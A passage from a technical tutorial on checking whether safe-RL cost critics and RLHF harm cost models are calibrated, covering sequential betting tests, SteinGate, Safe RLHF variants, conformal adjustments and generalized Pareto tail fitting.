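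A pass therefore applies only to the policy that produced the episodes. A claim about the next policy needs a limit on how much the update can change the policy. If an update shifts at most a share δ of the action probability in any state, the probability of any event over an episode of H steps can change by at most H × δ. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.0001, a true exceedance rate of 5% could rise to 15%. Practical updates usually change the policy much more than this, so the bound is rarely useful and the engineer has to test again.

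### How false alarms accumulate

If the engineer runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level during training and the critic's estimates are correct every time, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%. Adding episodes to a single sample and retesting also raises the false-alarm rate, but by less, because successive tests share data. For a two-sided 5% test of a normal mean, testing after each of ten equal batches raises the rate to about 19%.

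One remedy is to plan fewer tests, and another is to make each test stricter. The table compares three plans that use the one-sided binomial test with 1,000 fresh episodes each time. (The first plan's false-alarm rate is below 99.4% because the count is a whole number, which makes each test slightly stricter than 5%.)

| Plan | Exceedances needed to reject | Chance of any false alarm | Chance that one test detects a true rate of 7.5% |
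|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests at 5% | 63 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 tests at 1% | 68 | 4% | 82% |
| 100 tests at 0.05% | 75 | 4% | 52% |

With the 74 exceedances in the worked case, the critic would fail under the first two plans and pass under the third. Testing five times keeps most of the power, but if the critic becomes miscalibrated just after a test, the policy can train on its wrong estimates for a fifth of the run. Both corrected plans also require the engineer to choose the number of tests in advance.

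Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give an example of another problem with a fixed schedule. A weather forecaster plans to check a year of forecasts at the end of the year. If the forecasts are biased in opposite directions in the two halves of the year, they can look calibrated over the full year. If she notices the bias in June and tests then, an ordinary p-value is invalid because the data determined the sample size. A cost critic's error can also change sign during training, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

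### A test by betting

A sequential test can run after every episode and still keep the total false-alarm probability below 5%. In one version, the engineer starts with a value of 1 and updates it after each episode. If the episode's cost exceeds the critic's 95% quantile, the engineer doubles the value. Otherwise, the engineer multiplies it by 0.947. The engineer rejects the critic if the value ever reaches 20.

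The factor 0.947 is 0.90/0.95, which makes the bet fair if the critic is right. The expected factor is then

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

The value therefore neither rises nor falls on average, whatever happened before. If the engineer stops when it reaches 20, its expected value at that point is still at most 1. Because the value is never negative, 20 times the probability of reaching 20 can't be more than 1, so that probability is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes it as "quite tight" in practice. For this bet, the true false-alarm probability is about 4%, because the value usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

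The argument holds as long as the chance of an exceedance in each episode is at most 5%, given everything known before the episode starts. The policy and the critic can both change between episodes, and the episodes don't have to be independent. But the engineer must record the prediction and choose the bet before the cost is known. Training episodes can then serve as test data, provided the critic trains on each one only after the engineer has scored it.

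Parallel episodes need an order fixed in advance, such as the order in which they start. If crashes end episodes early and the engineer updates the value as each episode finishes, the test could reject a correct critic after a few crashes, while the safe episodes from the same batch are still running.

If the true exceedance rate is 10%, the logarithm of the value grows on average by

0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207

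per episode. Reaching ln 20 = 3.00 takes about 145 episodes at that rate, and the overshoot adds roughly ten more. This is close to the 150 episodes that a fixed-sample test needs for 80% power, and the engineer didn't have to choose a sample size.

A rejection means that at least one recorded prediction was wrong, possibly one from an earlier critic. *Monitoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecasts*, a paper on another sequential method from finance, notes that one-shot backtests do not show when a forecast became inadequate. The engineer can plot the betting test's value to see roughly when it began to climb.

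### Choosing and mixing bets

The 74 exceedances in the worked case change the value to

2^74 × 0.947^926 = 3.4

The final value, calculated with the exact factor 0.90/0.95, is far below 20, although an exact binomial test on the same data gave a p-value of about 0.0006. The order of the episodes doesn't affect the final value, but in some orders the value could have passed 20 earlier, and the engineer would already have rejected the critic.

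The bet performs poorly because it is tuned to a true rate of 10%. After each outcome, it multiplies the value by the outcome's probability at that rate divided by its probability at 5%, as in Wald's sequential test of the 1940s. A bet tuned to 7.5% multiplies the value by 1.5 after an exceedance and by 0.925/0.95 = 0.974 otherwise. Its value ends at about 202, so it must have reached 20 earlier.

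If the true rate is 7.5%, the second bet takes about 520 episodes to reach 20, while the first takes about 1,520. If the true rate is below 7.2%, the first bet typically loses value and may never detect the error. Trying several bets and reporting the best one would raise the false-alarm rate.

The solution is to divide the starting value among several bets and add up the results. Each bet is fair, so the total is too. In the worked case, bets tuned to 7.5%, 10% and 20% would end at 202, 3.4 and practically zero if each received the full starting value. With a third on each, the total is 68, still well above 20. With N equal bets, the total is at least 1/N of what the best bet would reach alone. At a true rate of 7.5%, using three bets delays detection by at most about 190 episodes compared with using only the bet tuned to that rate.

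Mixing can also help when a critic gets worse during training. A bet loses value while the critic is correct. With a true rate of 5%, 500 episodes typically reduce the first bet to about 0.0002. If the rate then rises to 10%, the bet needs about 550 more episodes to reach 20, compared with 145 if it had started from 1. Resetting the value to 1 after each policy update would avoid this delay, but every reset would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm. Instead, the engineer can hold back part of the starting value for bets that begin later. If a tenth of it begins just as the critic fails, that bet needs about 260 episodes to grow the required 200-fold.

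Bets can also depend on the state, since the engineer knows the state before the outcome. In the previous section's first example, the exceedance rate was exactly 5% overall but 21% near people. Betting on every episode would lose value. If the engineer bets only when the robot starts near people, the value reaches 20 after about 29 such starts, or about 146 episodes in all.

Arnold and colleagues base their tests on the PIT and show that any probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 is a valid bet, because it averages 1 when PIT values are uniform. The simple quantile bet is a density that equals 2 above 0.95 and 0.947 below it. A density that rises further near 1 also takes into account how far costs fall into the tail. For example, the engineer could multiply the value by 1.3 for a cost between 24 and 30, 1.7 for a higher cost, and 0.976 for a cost of 24 or less. The worked case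 would then end at about 380. In their simulations, sequential tests had power competitive with that of established fixed-sample tests. Their case study was on weather forecasts, not cost critics.

### Betting on CVaR

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, extended the method to risk measures used by banks, including quantiles and CVaR. Their test of CVaR uses the predicted quantile v, the predicted CVaR c and the observed cost y. With tail share ε, the payoff is

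X = max(0, y − v)/(ε × (c − v))

After each episode, the engineer multiplies the value by 1 − b + bX, where b is the share of the value placed on the bet. If both predictions are right, X averages 1. If the true CVaR is above c, X averages more than 1 even if v is wrong, because a wrong quantile can only raise the average of X, as with the R statistic. For the same reason, a wrong quantile can lead to a rejection even when the predicted CVaR is right.

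In the worked case, the denominator is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. With b = 0.025, a cost of 24 or less multiplies the value by 0.975, a cost of 33 by 1.725, and a cost of 250 by almost 20. The average payoff over the 1,000 episodes is 0.074 × 9/0.3 = 2.22. If the true exceedance rate is 7.4% and the tail is exponential with mean excess 9, the value reaches 20 in about 260 episodes with this bet. The best bet on the exceedance count alone would take about 560 episodes.

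The test needs many more episodes when only the predicted size of the exceedances is wrong. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, study forecasts with a correct quantile and an underestimated gap between the quantile and CVaR. They derive an approximate minimum sample size by treating every exceedance as equally large. If the forecast mean excess is 6 and the true one is 9, this approximation gives about 800 episodes. The true number is higher because excesses vary. With an exponential tail, the test needs about 1,450 episodes even with the best fixed b.

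Wang and colleagues set b from past data and don't assume a particular loss distribution or independent losses. They list the CVaR tests of Acerbi and Szekely and of Bayer and Dimitriadis as valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Some critics output CVaR without a quantile. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026), an October preprint, constructs tests for this case, but these tests require more assumptions about how the losses arise.

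Ruodu Wang, who co-wrote *E-backtesting*, describes its results on daily returns of the NASDAQ index from 2005 to 2021. The method rejected Gaussian forecasts within months of the 2007–2008 crisis. Heavier-tailed forecasts lasted longer, but evidence eventually built up against them too. A forecast deliberately set 10% above one of the heavy-tailed estimates was never rejected. Wang suggests treating moderate values as early warnings and higher ones as grounds for rejection. An engineer testing a cost critic could respond to a value of 5 by running more episodes. Unlike extra episodes after a doubtful binomial count, these don't raise the false-alarm rate, because the betting test is valid at every moment.

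### SteinGate

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, UAI 2026) also checks safety repeatedly during training, but it compares the policy's costs with a reference distribution that the user considers safe. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1, so every violation counts the same however large it is. The reference distribution combines a probability of zero cost, a probability of reaching the limit, and a smooth distribution in between. In the experiments, the smooth part was a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 29% of the limit.

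For capped and zero costs, SteinGate adds a penalty if too many episodes reach the limit or too few have zero cost. Differences in the safer direction add nothing. For the costs in between, it uses a kernelised Stein discrepancy. Let s(c) be the slope of the logarithm of the reference density at cost c. If costs follow the reference, then for any suitable smooth function f, the average of

s(c) × f(c) + f′(c)

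is zero. The discrepancy is based on the largest departure from zero over a broad class of functions f. SteinGate can calculate it from the observed costs and s alone, without fitting a distribution to rare high costs.

The method adds the weighted penalties to the reference's own risk and compares the total with a budget of 0.10. If the total is within the budget, the next update improves reward. Otherwise, the update reduces cost regardless of reward. The method does not use a multiplier to trade reward against cost.

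Chemingui and colleagues tested SteinGate on four navigation tasks and four movement tasks with speed limits, with 10 million training steps and six training runs per method. The table shows the navigation results for SteinGate, CPO and EVO, a method that models the cost tail with extreme value theory. The first number is the percentage of episodes in the last fifth of training that stayed within the cost limit of 25. The number in brackets is the average reward in those episodes.

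| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8 (19.21) | 98.8 (3.68) | 98.7 (9.77) |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5 (47.16) | 99.0 (44.27) | 99.2 (46.15) |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7 (22.86) | 99.7 (3.23) | 99.8 (12.65) |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8 (18.24) | 99.5 (15.64) | 99.7 (16.77) |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and earned more reward. Tuning may explain part of the difference in reward, because EVO's official code does not document several settings and Chemingui and colleagues had to choose them after a limited search.

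The theory behind SteinGate gives a condition under which a small enough update keeps the next policy within the risk budget with high probability. The experiments don't come close to meeting it. Each check on the Goal tasks used 16 episodes, so at 95% confidence the theory's allowance for sampling error in the shares of zero and capped costs is 0.77, while the whole budget is 0.10. The guarantee also covers only one update at a time, and the chances of failure add up over the 625 updates in 10 million steps on these tasks.

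The practical version of SteinGate also has an override that replaces the Stein bound with the risk measured in the sample when almost no episodes reach the limit and the sample risk is below the reference risk. Most decisions may have depended on this override. Judging by the published settings, the risk measure is roughly the share of episodes that cost more than half the limit. For the Beta(2, 5) distribution, that share is about 0.11, which is over the budget, so the Stein bound alone could never permit a reward update. If this reading is right, the practical rule on the Goal tasks was roughly to improve reward if no episode reached the limit and at most one of the 16 cost more than half of it.

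SteinGate tests whether costs look safe, not whether the critic is calibrated, whichever rule made the decisions. The critic's predictions don't affect the check, so a safe policy can pass even if the critic predicts ten times the true cost. The critic still matters because SteinGate builds on CPO, which uses predicted costs to decide how to change the policy. The engineer can use the same 16 episodes for a betting test of the critic, as long as they store its predictions before running the episodes.

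## Cost models trained on human judgements of harm

A simulator records every collision, so an engineer can compare a critic's prediction with a known cost, but there is no such record of how harmful a language model's answer is. Developers therefore train a cost model, a network that scores the harmfulness of a response, on judgements from human raters. When the language model is trained, this score replaces the observed cost, so an error in the score is also an error in the quantity the penalty is meant to control. Scoring fresh responses with the same cost model can't reveal such an error, so the scores have to be tested against new human labels.

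### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's preferences between responses, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harm and treated harm as a constraint. Raters labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the safety labels and harmlessness rankings were used to train a cost model.

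For two responses to one prompt, let a be the score of the one ranked more harmful and b the score of the other. Let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model's loss is

−ln σ(a − b) − ln σ(s_a × a) − ln σ(s_b × b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The first term rewards ordering the responses correctly, and the other two reward giving each score the correct sign. Dai and colleagues treat zero as the score of an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, so σ(C) is the probability that a response with score C is more harmful than the border case.

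They would have liked every response to score zero or less, but this is hard to enforce, so they limited the mean score instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. A moving average of the cost model's scores drives the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average score − limit)

With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average score of −1 against a limit of −3, λ rises to 1.08. Human labels affect this update only by training the cost model, much as observed costs affect WCSAC's multiplier only by training its critic.

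Raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. This is good evidence that the policy improved, but it doesn't show whether a given cost score corresponds to a given risk.

### What a calibrated score would mean

A cost model is calibrated if its score maps to the probability that people judge the response harmful. Under the natural mapping for Safe RLHF, σ(C), raters should judge as harmful 50% of responses with a score of 0, 4.7% of those with a score of −3 and 0.7% of those with a score of −5.

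A cost model trained on the labels alone would minimise its loss at exactly these probabilities, but the ranking term can pull the scores away from them. Suppose raters label response A harmful 30% of the time and response B 10% of the time, but rank A as more harmful 95% of the time because the difference is easy to see side by side. The scores that minimise the combined loss then imply 35% for A and 5% for B. The average is still right, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the ranking term unchanged. But the estimate for B is half the rate at which raters label it harmful, which pushes the policy toward B during training.

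A mean score can't be interpreted as an amount of harm until someone tests how scores map to harm. Even if σ(C) is exactly the probability that a response is harmful, a limit on the mean score can pass the more harmful of two policies. Suppose the limit is −3. A policy that scores −5 on 90% of its responses and +12 on the rest passes with a mean of −3.3, although 10.6% of its responses are harmful. A policy that always scores −2.9 fails, although only 5.2% of its responses are harmful.

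CVaR has the same problem. If the worst 5% of scores rise from 6 to 12, CVaR doubles, but the implied probability of harm in those responses rises only from 99.8% to almost 100%. The higher score could reflect more severe harm or more confidence that the response is harmful, and the loss doesn't separate the two.

Averaging σ(C) instead of C gives a predicted share of harmful responses, which the engineer can check against labels. If the labels are only "safe" or "harmful" and fewer than 5% of responses are harmful, CVaR provides no information beyond this share, as with rare episode costs. The tail is meaningful only if raters grade severity on an agreed scale.

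### A test against human labels

The engineer freezes the policy and the cost model, draws new prompts from the mix expected in deployment, and samples one response to each. A result for one sampling setting may not hold for another. Dai and colleagues, for example, trained with a temperature of 1.2, which makes responses more varied, but plotted the scores of responses generated by always choosing the most likely next word.

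Labelling a response takes much more effort than scoring it, so the engineer can score many responses and label only some. Harmful responses scored as safe are most common just below zero, so the engineer should label extra responses in that range. Responses to prompts from rare harm categories also need extra labels, because the cost model had few such examples to learn from. Raters should not see the scores.

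In this invented example, the engineer scores 100,000 responses and has 2,000 of them labelled. The predicted share is the average of σ(C) in each group.

| Group | Share of all responses | Labelled | Predicted harmful | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0 | 3% | 200 | 80% | 150 (75%) |
| Score from −2 to 0 | 5% | 500 | 25% | 100 (20%) |
| Score below −2, rare harm category | 2% | 500 | 2% | 40 (8%) |
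| Score below −2, other prompts | 90% | 800 | 1% | 4 (0.5%) |

Of the 1,800 labelled responses with scores of zero or less, raters judged 144 harmful, or 8%. This figure is far too high for the policy as a whole, because the engineer deliberately looked where harm was likely. Weighting each group by its share of all responses gives

0.05 × 20% + 0.02 × 8% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.61%

So 1.61% of the policy's responses are harmful but scored as safe. Another 2.25% (0.03 × 75%) are harmful and scored as harmful. The cost model therefore scores about 42% of all harmful responses as safe.

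The cost model overestimates the overall rate of harm, predicting 4.6% when the rate based on the labels is 3.9%. But it underestimates harm in the rare categories, where it predicts 10 harmful responses among the 500 labelled and raters find 40. A test of the overall rate would not detect this underestimate.

The 1.61% estimate has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, most of which comes from the four harmful responses in the largest group. Labelling 1,800 responses drawn at random from those scored as safe would give a standard error of about 0.29 points and include only about 37 responses from the rare categories. The uneven sample is therefore slightly more precise overall and much more informative about rare harms.

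### When raters disagree

Raters often disagree about harm. In Safe RLHF, raters agreed on safety 66.53% of the time, even though the developers had used a screening test to select only 70 of about 200 candidates. Two raters would agree at about this rate if each independently departed from the common view 21% of the time.

The engineer has to decide before collecting labels whether the score should match the share of raters who see harm or the majority view. If 30% of raters would call a response harmful, a single label is "harmful" 30% of the time, but a majority of three raters is "harmful" only 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16%. One label per response, from a randomly chosen rater, is enough to test the score against the share of raters, but testing it against the majority view takes several labels per response.

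Mistaken labels matter most where harm is rare. If raters wrongly label 0.5% of safe responses harmful, these errors alone would produce the four cases in the largest group of the example. Dai and colleagues accepted a batch of labels if their own checks agreed with at least 90% of a sample, which is reasonable for training data but too loose for measuring a harm rate of 1% or 2%. Additional raters should review every response labelled harmful in a low-risk group, along with a random sample of those labelled safe. Checking only the harmful labels could lower the estimate but never raise it.

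### How training changes the mapping

Even if a score of −5 means a 1% risk before training, it can mean a much higher risk afterwards. RLHF usually penalises departures from the starting model, with a weight β. At the exact optimum, training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(net reward/β), where the net reward is the reward minus the cost penalty. In Safe RLHF, β equals 0.1 when the Lagrange multiplier on the cost is 1.

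Suppose the cost model gives a score of −5 to a set of responses to some prompt, 1% of which are harmful, and the reward model scores the harmful ones 0.3 higher because they answer the question more fully. All the responses get the same cost penalty, so training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a harmful response by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20. The harmful share at that cost score rises from 1% to 17%, although the cost model hasn't changed. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it shifts the share in the same direction.

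Labels collected before training can't establish that the cost model is calibrated for the trained policy. Safe RLHF partly addresses this by collecting new responses and training a new cost model in each round. The cost models classified 95.62% of test responses correctly in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The drop may reflect harder cases, since researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round on. But each figure comes from a different model and different data, so the figures don't measure how one cost model deteriorates as a policy trains against it.

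### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, trains a policy on the others, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the policy's mean score:

mean + t × (standard deviation)/√m

Here m is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t distribution. The method returns the policy only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. To make the policy more likely to pass this test, training uses a pessimistic estimate of the mean score. If the chosen error rate is 10%, at most 10% of runs should return a policy whose true mean score exceeds the limit.

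The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm as judged by people. If 4,000 responses have a mean score of −3.2 and a standard deviation of 5, the upper bound is −3.1 and the policy passes a limit of −3. Because the calculation uses only the scores, the result is the same whether raters would judge none of those responses harmful or a tenth of them.

The limit is also arbitrary in HC-RLHF, which trains its cost model on rankings alone. Chittepu and colleagues leave out Safe RLHF's label terms because they think these terms artificially spread the scores apart. But only the label terms tie a score of zero to human judgements. Without them, subtracting 100 from every score would leave the loss unchanged and let almost any policy meet the limit.

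In 30 trials with an error rate of 10%, every policy passed the final test and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so the trials barely support the claim about scores. The evidence on harm itself is weaker. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF less harmful in 29, with 25 ties. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts don't change after training, which fails if users learn to rephrase requests that the model refuses.

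### Stochastic dominance

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, aims for a policy whose costs are no higher than a reference policy's at any quantile. This means the reference policy's costs stochastically dominate the trained policy's. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

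Full dominance has an advantage over a limit on the mean because it doesn't require the scores to have a unit. If the new policy's scores are no higher than the reference's at any quantile, that stays true after any increasing transformation, including the unknown one from score to probability of harm. The new policy would therefore produce harmful responses no more often than the reference. This holds only if the same increasing mapping applies to both policies, and training against the score can break that condition.

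In practice, RAD enforces a looser requirement. At each quantile level, it measures how far the new policy's score is below the reference's, counting zero where the new policy is worse, and it requires the average to be at least 10. Suppose the new policy's scores are 12 lower than the reference's at every level up to 0.95 and 40 higher above that. The average is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, so the policy passes, although its CVaR at tail share 0.05 is 40 higher than the reference's.

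Putting all the weight on the upper quantiles targets CVaR directly. Even then, the theorem guarantees the full improvement of 10 only if the new policy is no worse at any quantile level with nonzero weight. The theorem again applies to scores, and this cost model also learned only from rankings.

The cost model scored 97% of responses from the CVaR version of RAD as safe, compared with 93% from Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, Safe RLHF won 24.9%, and the rest were ties. These percentages varied by about 7 points between three training runs, so the comparisons give little support for the improvement in the cost model's scores. Two other versions that emphasise the upper tail did somewhat better, winning about 28% and 30% of comparisons and losing about 20%.

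### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that rankings damage a cost model. K responses to one prompt produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels. In their example, one safe response scores −0.9, and raters always rank a second safe response as more harmful. With five responses, and so twice as many comparisons as labels, the second response scores about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

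This argument doesn't apply to the loss that Dai and colleagues published, because every comparison includes the labels of both responses, so comparisons can't outnumber labels as K grows. With equal numbers of each, the second response in the example scores −0.45 and is still classified as safe. Rankings can still distort the probabilities, as they did for responses A and B, but more comparisons alone don't raise a safe response's score above zero.

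The practical complaint about the Safe RLHF cost model is that it reacts to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score to a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so if it is calibrated, the mean score is the share of harmful responses. They count any information that could help a wrongdoer as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, so their raters measure a somewhat different kind of harm. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined loss did.

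To check the two cost models, Pandit and colleagues had experts judge responses to 1,000 prompts from each of two policies:

| Policy | Cost model | Scored as safe | Harmful among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | New classifier | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

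The two models were about equally likely to be wrong when they scored a response as safe, but they accepted different numbers of responses. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, the older cost model rejected at least 628 that the experts considered safe, while the new classifier accepted nine times as many harmful ones as the older model did. A fair comparison would require adjusting the thresholds so that both models accept the same number of responses.

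Only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses passed its own cost model, which is odd because Dai and colleagues trained the policy toward a mean score of −3 or lower. The new prompts included many attempts to trick the model, so the score that separates safe from harmful responses may have shifted. If so, a different threshold might remove much of the older model's disadvantage.

The word "certifiable" refers to the penalty. Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only when the mean score is over the limit. They prove that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes non-negative rewards, and if rewards can be as low as −R, the weight must be at least 2R/ε. In practice, they chose a moderate weight by experiment, and training may not find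 the best policy. Even with a large enough weight and the best policy, the theorem would bound only the mean of the classifier's scores. The classifier scored 898 of their own policy's responses as safe, and 56 of those were harmful.

### Reward models that predict intervals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict several quantiles of a human rating instead of one score. They then apply a conformal method, which uses held-out cases to set the width of intervals meant to contain 90% of ratings. One of their three datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, grades the severity of harm, so the approach could also suit cost models.

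On that dataset, they ranked the test cases by interval width and measured the error on the half with the narrowest intervals. The mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best competing method and 0.173 for a standard model on randomly chosen cases. Interval width is therefore a useful sign of which predictions to trust. However, this comparison doesn't test calibration, which would require counting how often the 90% intervals contain the human rating. That half may also consist mostly of plainly harmless or plainly harmful responses, so the result is weak evidence about borderline ones.

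The coverage guarantee also assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues warn that a severe shift during policy training could make the intervals unreliable, and they leave broader tests in live training to future work. For a cost model, an engineer could check coverage by having raters grade the current policy's responses and counting the ratings above the upper end of the interval. If the interval leaves 5% on each side, about 50 of 1,000 graded responses should have ratings above it, and the engineer can apply the exact binomial test to the count, as with episode costs.

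## Correcting a miscalibrated estimate

The way an estimate fails a test often points to the cause of the error, and so to the correction to try first.

| Test result | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many costs exceed the quantile, but by the predicted amount on average | The tail has the right shape but lies too low, as the Huber loss can cause | Add a constant to the quantile and to CVaR |
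| The right number of costs exceed the quantile, but by too much | A Gaussian critic, or too few quantiles in the tail | Fit the tail to observed costs |
| One group fails although the overall rate is right | Few training episodes from that group, or a feature missing from the critic's inputs | Collect more episodes from the group and adjust its predictions separately |
| The error grows during training | The policy moves toward actions whose cost the critic underestimates | Train the critic on recent episodes and keep updating the adjustment |

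The worked case needs the first two remedies, because 74 costs exceed 24 when 50 were expected, and their mean excess is 9 instead of 6. Both remedies adjust the critic's output without changing the network. Retraining with a different loss or more quantiles may remove the cause of the miscalibration, but the new critic needs its own test.

### Moving the quantile

Split conformal prediction corrects a quantile with a single number. For a critic that predicts the 95% quantile, the engineer takes these steps:

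1. Collect K fresh episodes with the policy and critic frozen.
2. Subtract the predicted quantile from each observed cost. This error is positive when the cost exceeds the prediction.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at rank (K + 1) × 0.95, rounded up.
4. Add that error to every future prediction.

With 1,000 episodes, the rank is 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the engineer takes the 951st smallest error. In the worked case that error is about 2.6, and adding it raises the quantile from 24 to 26.6.

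The CVaR estimate is still too low. If the engineer keeps the critic's mean excess of 6, CVaR rises only to 32.6, while the worst 50 episodes average 36.7. Costs above the quantile of 26.6 exceed it by about 10.1 on average, so the tail needs its own correction. Without one, the multiplier update would use an excess of 2.6 over the limit instead of 6.7, and the multiplier would rise about 40% as fast as it should.

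The guarantee for the quantile requires only that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 old episodes and the new one is equally probable. The cost distribution can have any shape. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks. It exceeds the 951st smallest old error only if its rank is 952 or higher, which has probability 50/1,001, just under 5%. Ties can make the rate lower. Independent episodes from one frozen policy are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the critic has trained on the calibration episodes, or if the policy changes afterwards.

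The 5% exceedance rate is also an average over possible batches of calibration episodes. For any one batch, the adjusted quantile's true exceedance rate is fixed but unknown. With 1,000 episodes per batch, that rate lies between 3.7% and 6.4% for about 95% of batches.

The rank can't be larger than K, so the method needs at least 19 episodes at level 0.95 and 999 at level 0.999. With exactly 19 episodes, the guarantee holds but the adjustment is unreliable. It equals the largest error in the batch, and there is a 13.5% chance (0.90 raised to the power 19) that the true exceedance rate is above 10%.

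A single adjustment also can't correct errors that cancel between groups. In the earlier example of starts in an empty room and starts near people, the adjustment would be almost zero, because the overall exceedance rate was already 5%. Adjusting each group separately would correct the estimates for both, but each group would need enough episodes of its own.

In WCSAC, adding one constant to every prediction would correct the multiplier update but leave the critic's ranking of actions as it was.

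### Updating the adjustment as episodes arrive

Exchangeability fails during training because the policy keeps changing. Adaptive conformal prediction responds by changing the tail share after each episode:

new share = old share + δ × (0.05 − e)

Here e is 1 if the cost exceeded the adjusted quantile and 0 otherwise, and δ is a step size. With δ = 0.01, an exceedance lowers the share from 0.05 to 0.0405, which raises the next quantile. Each episode without an exceedance raises the share by 0.0005, so 19 of them offset one exceedance. If the share falls to zero or below, the engineer predicts the maximum possible cost, which no episode can exceed.

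This rule limits the number of exceedances without any assumption about the data. Summing the updates over 1,000 episodes gives

exceedances = 50 + (first share − last share)/0.01

An exceedance can happen only while the share is above zero, and each one lowers the share by 0.0095, so the share never falls below −0.0095. If the share starts at 0.05, 1,000 episodes can contain at most 50 + 5.95 exceedances, which rounds down to 55. This holds even if the policy changes after every episode.

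The bound limits only the overall number of exceedances. They can still be large or concentrated near people, and the rule can meet the bound by alternating between predictions that are far too low and far too high. A larger δ makes the rule react faster to a change in the policy, but it also makes the predicted quantile, and any penalty based on it, less steady.

*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) applies the method to safe control. Its controller uses a function h, which is positive in safe states, instead of a cost critic. For each action, a learned model of the robot's motion is used to predict the value of h after the next step. The controller subtracts a conformal error margin from this prediction and allows the action only if the result is at least a fixed fraction of h's current value.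 It then chooses the allowed action closest to the one it would otherwise have taken.

In simulation, a mobile robot had to avoid a circular obstacle, and a pendulum had to stay within a safe range of angles and speeds. The tail share for the robot was 0.05. Over ten learning runs of 50 episodes each, h stayed positive in both tasks with all three types of motion model that Zhou and colleagues tried. On the robot task, a controller with the same condition but no conformal margin hit the obstacle.

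These results show that the margin helped, but not that it was calibrated. Showing calibration would require counting how often the true value fell outside the margin, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. The margin is probably wider than necessary, because it uses the absolute size of the error even though only errors in one direction are dangerous. They also state the 95% guarantee for each step, whereas the adaptive update controls only the average over many steps.

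### Fitting the tail

To correct how far costs go beyond the quantile, the engineer can fit a curve to the observed excesses. Extreme value theory supplies a standard choice. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. For a threshold u, the probability that an excess is larger than x is

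(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. A shape of zero gives the exponential tail that the critic predicts in the worked case. A positive shape gives a heavier tail, with an infinite mean if the shape is 1 or more. A negative shape gives a tail that ends at a maximum.

Let s be the share of costs above the threshold divided by the tail share of interest. The quantile and CVaR are then

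quantile = u + (σ/ξ) × (s^ξ − 1)

CVaR = u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

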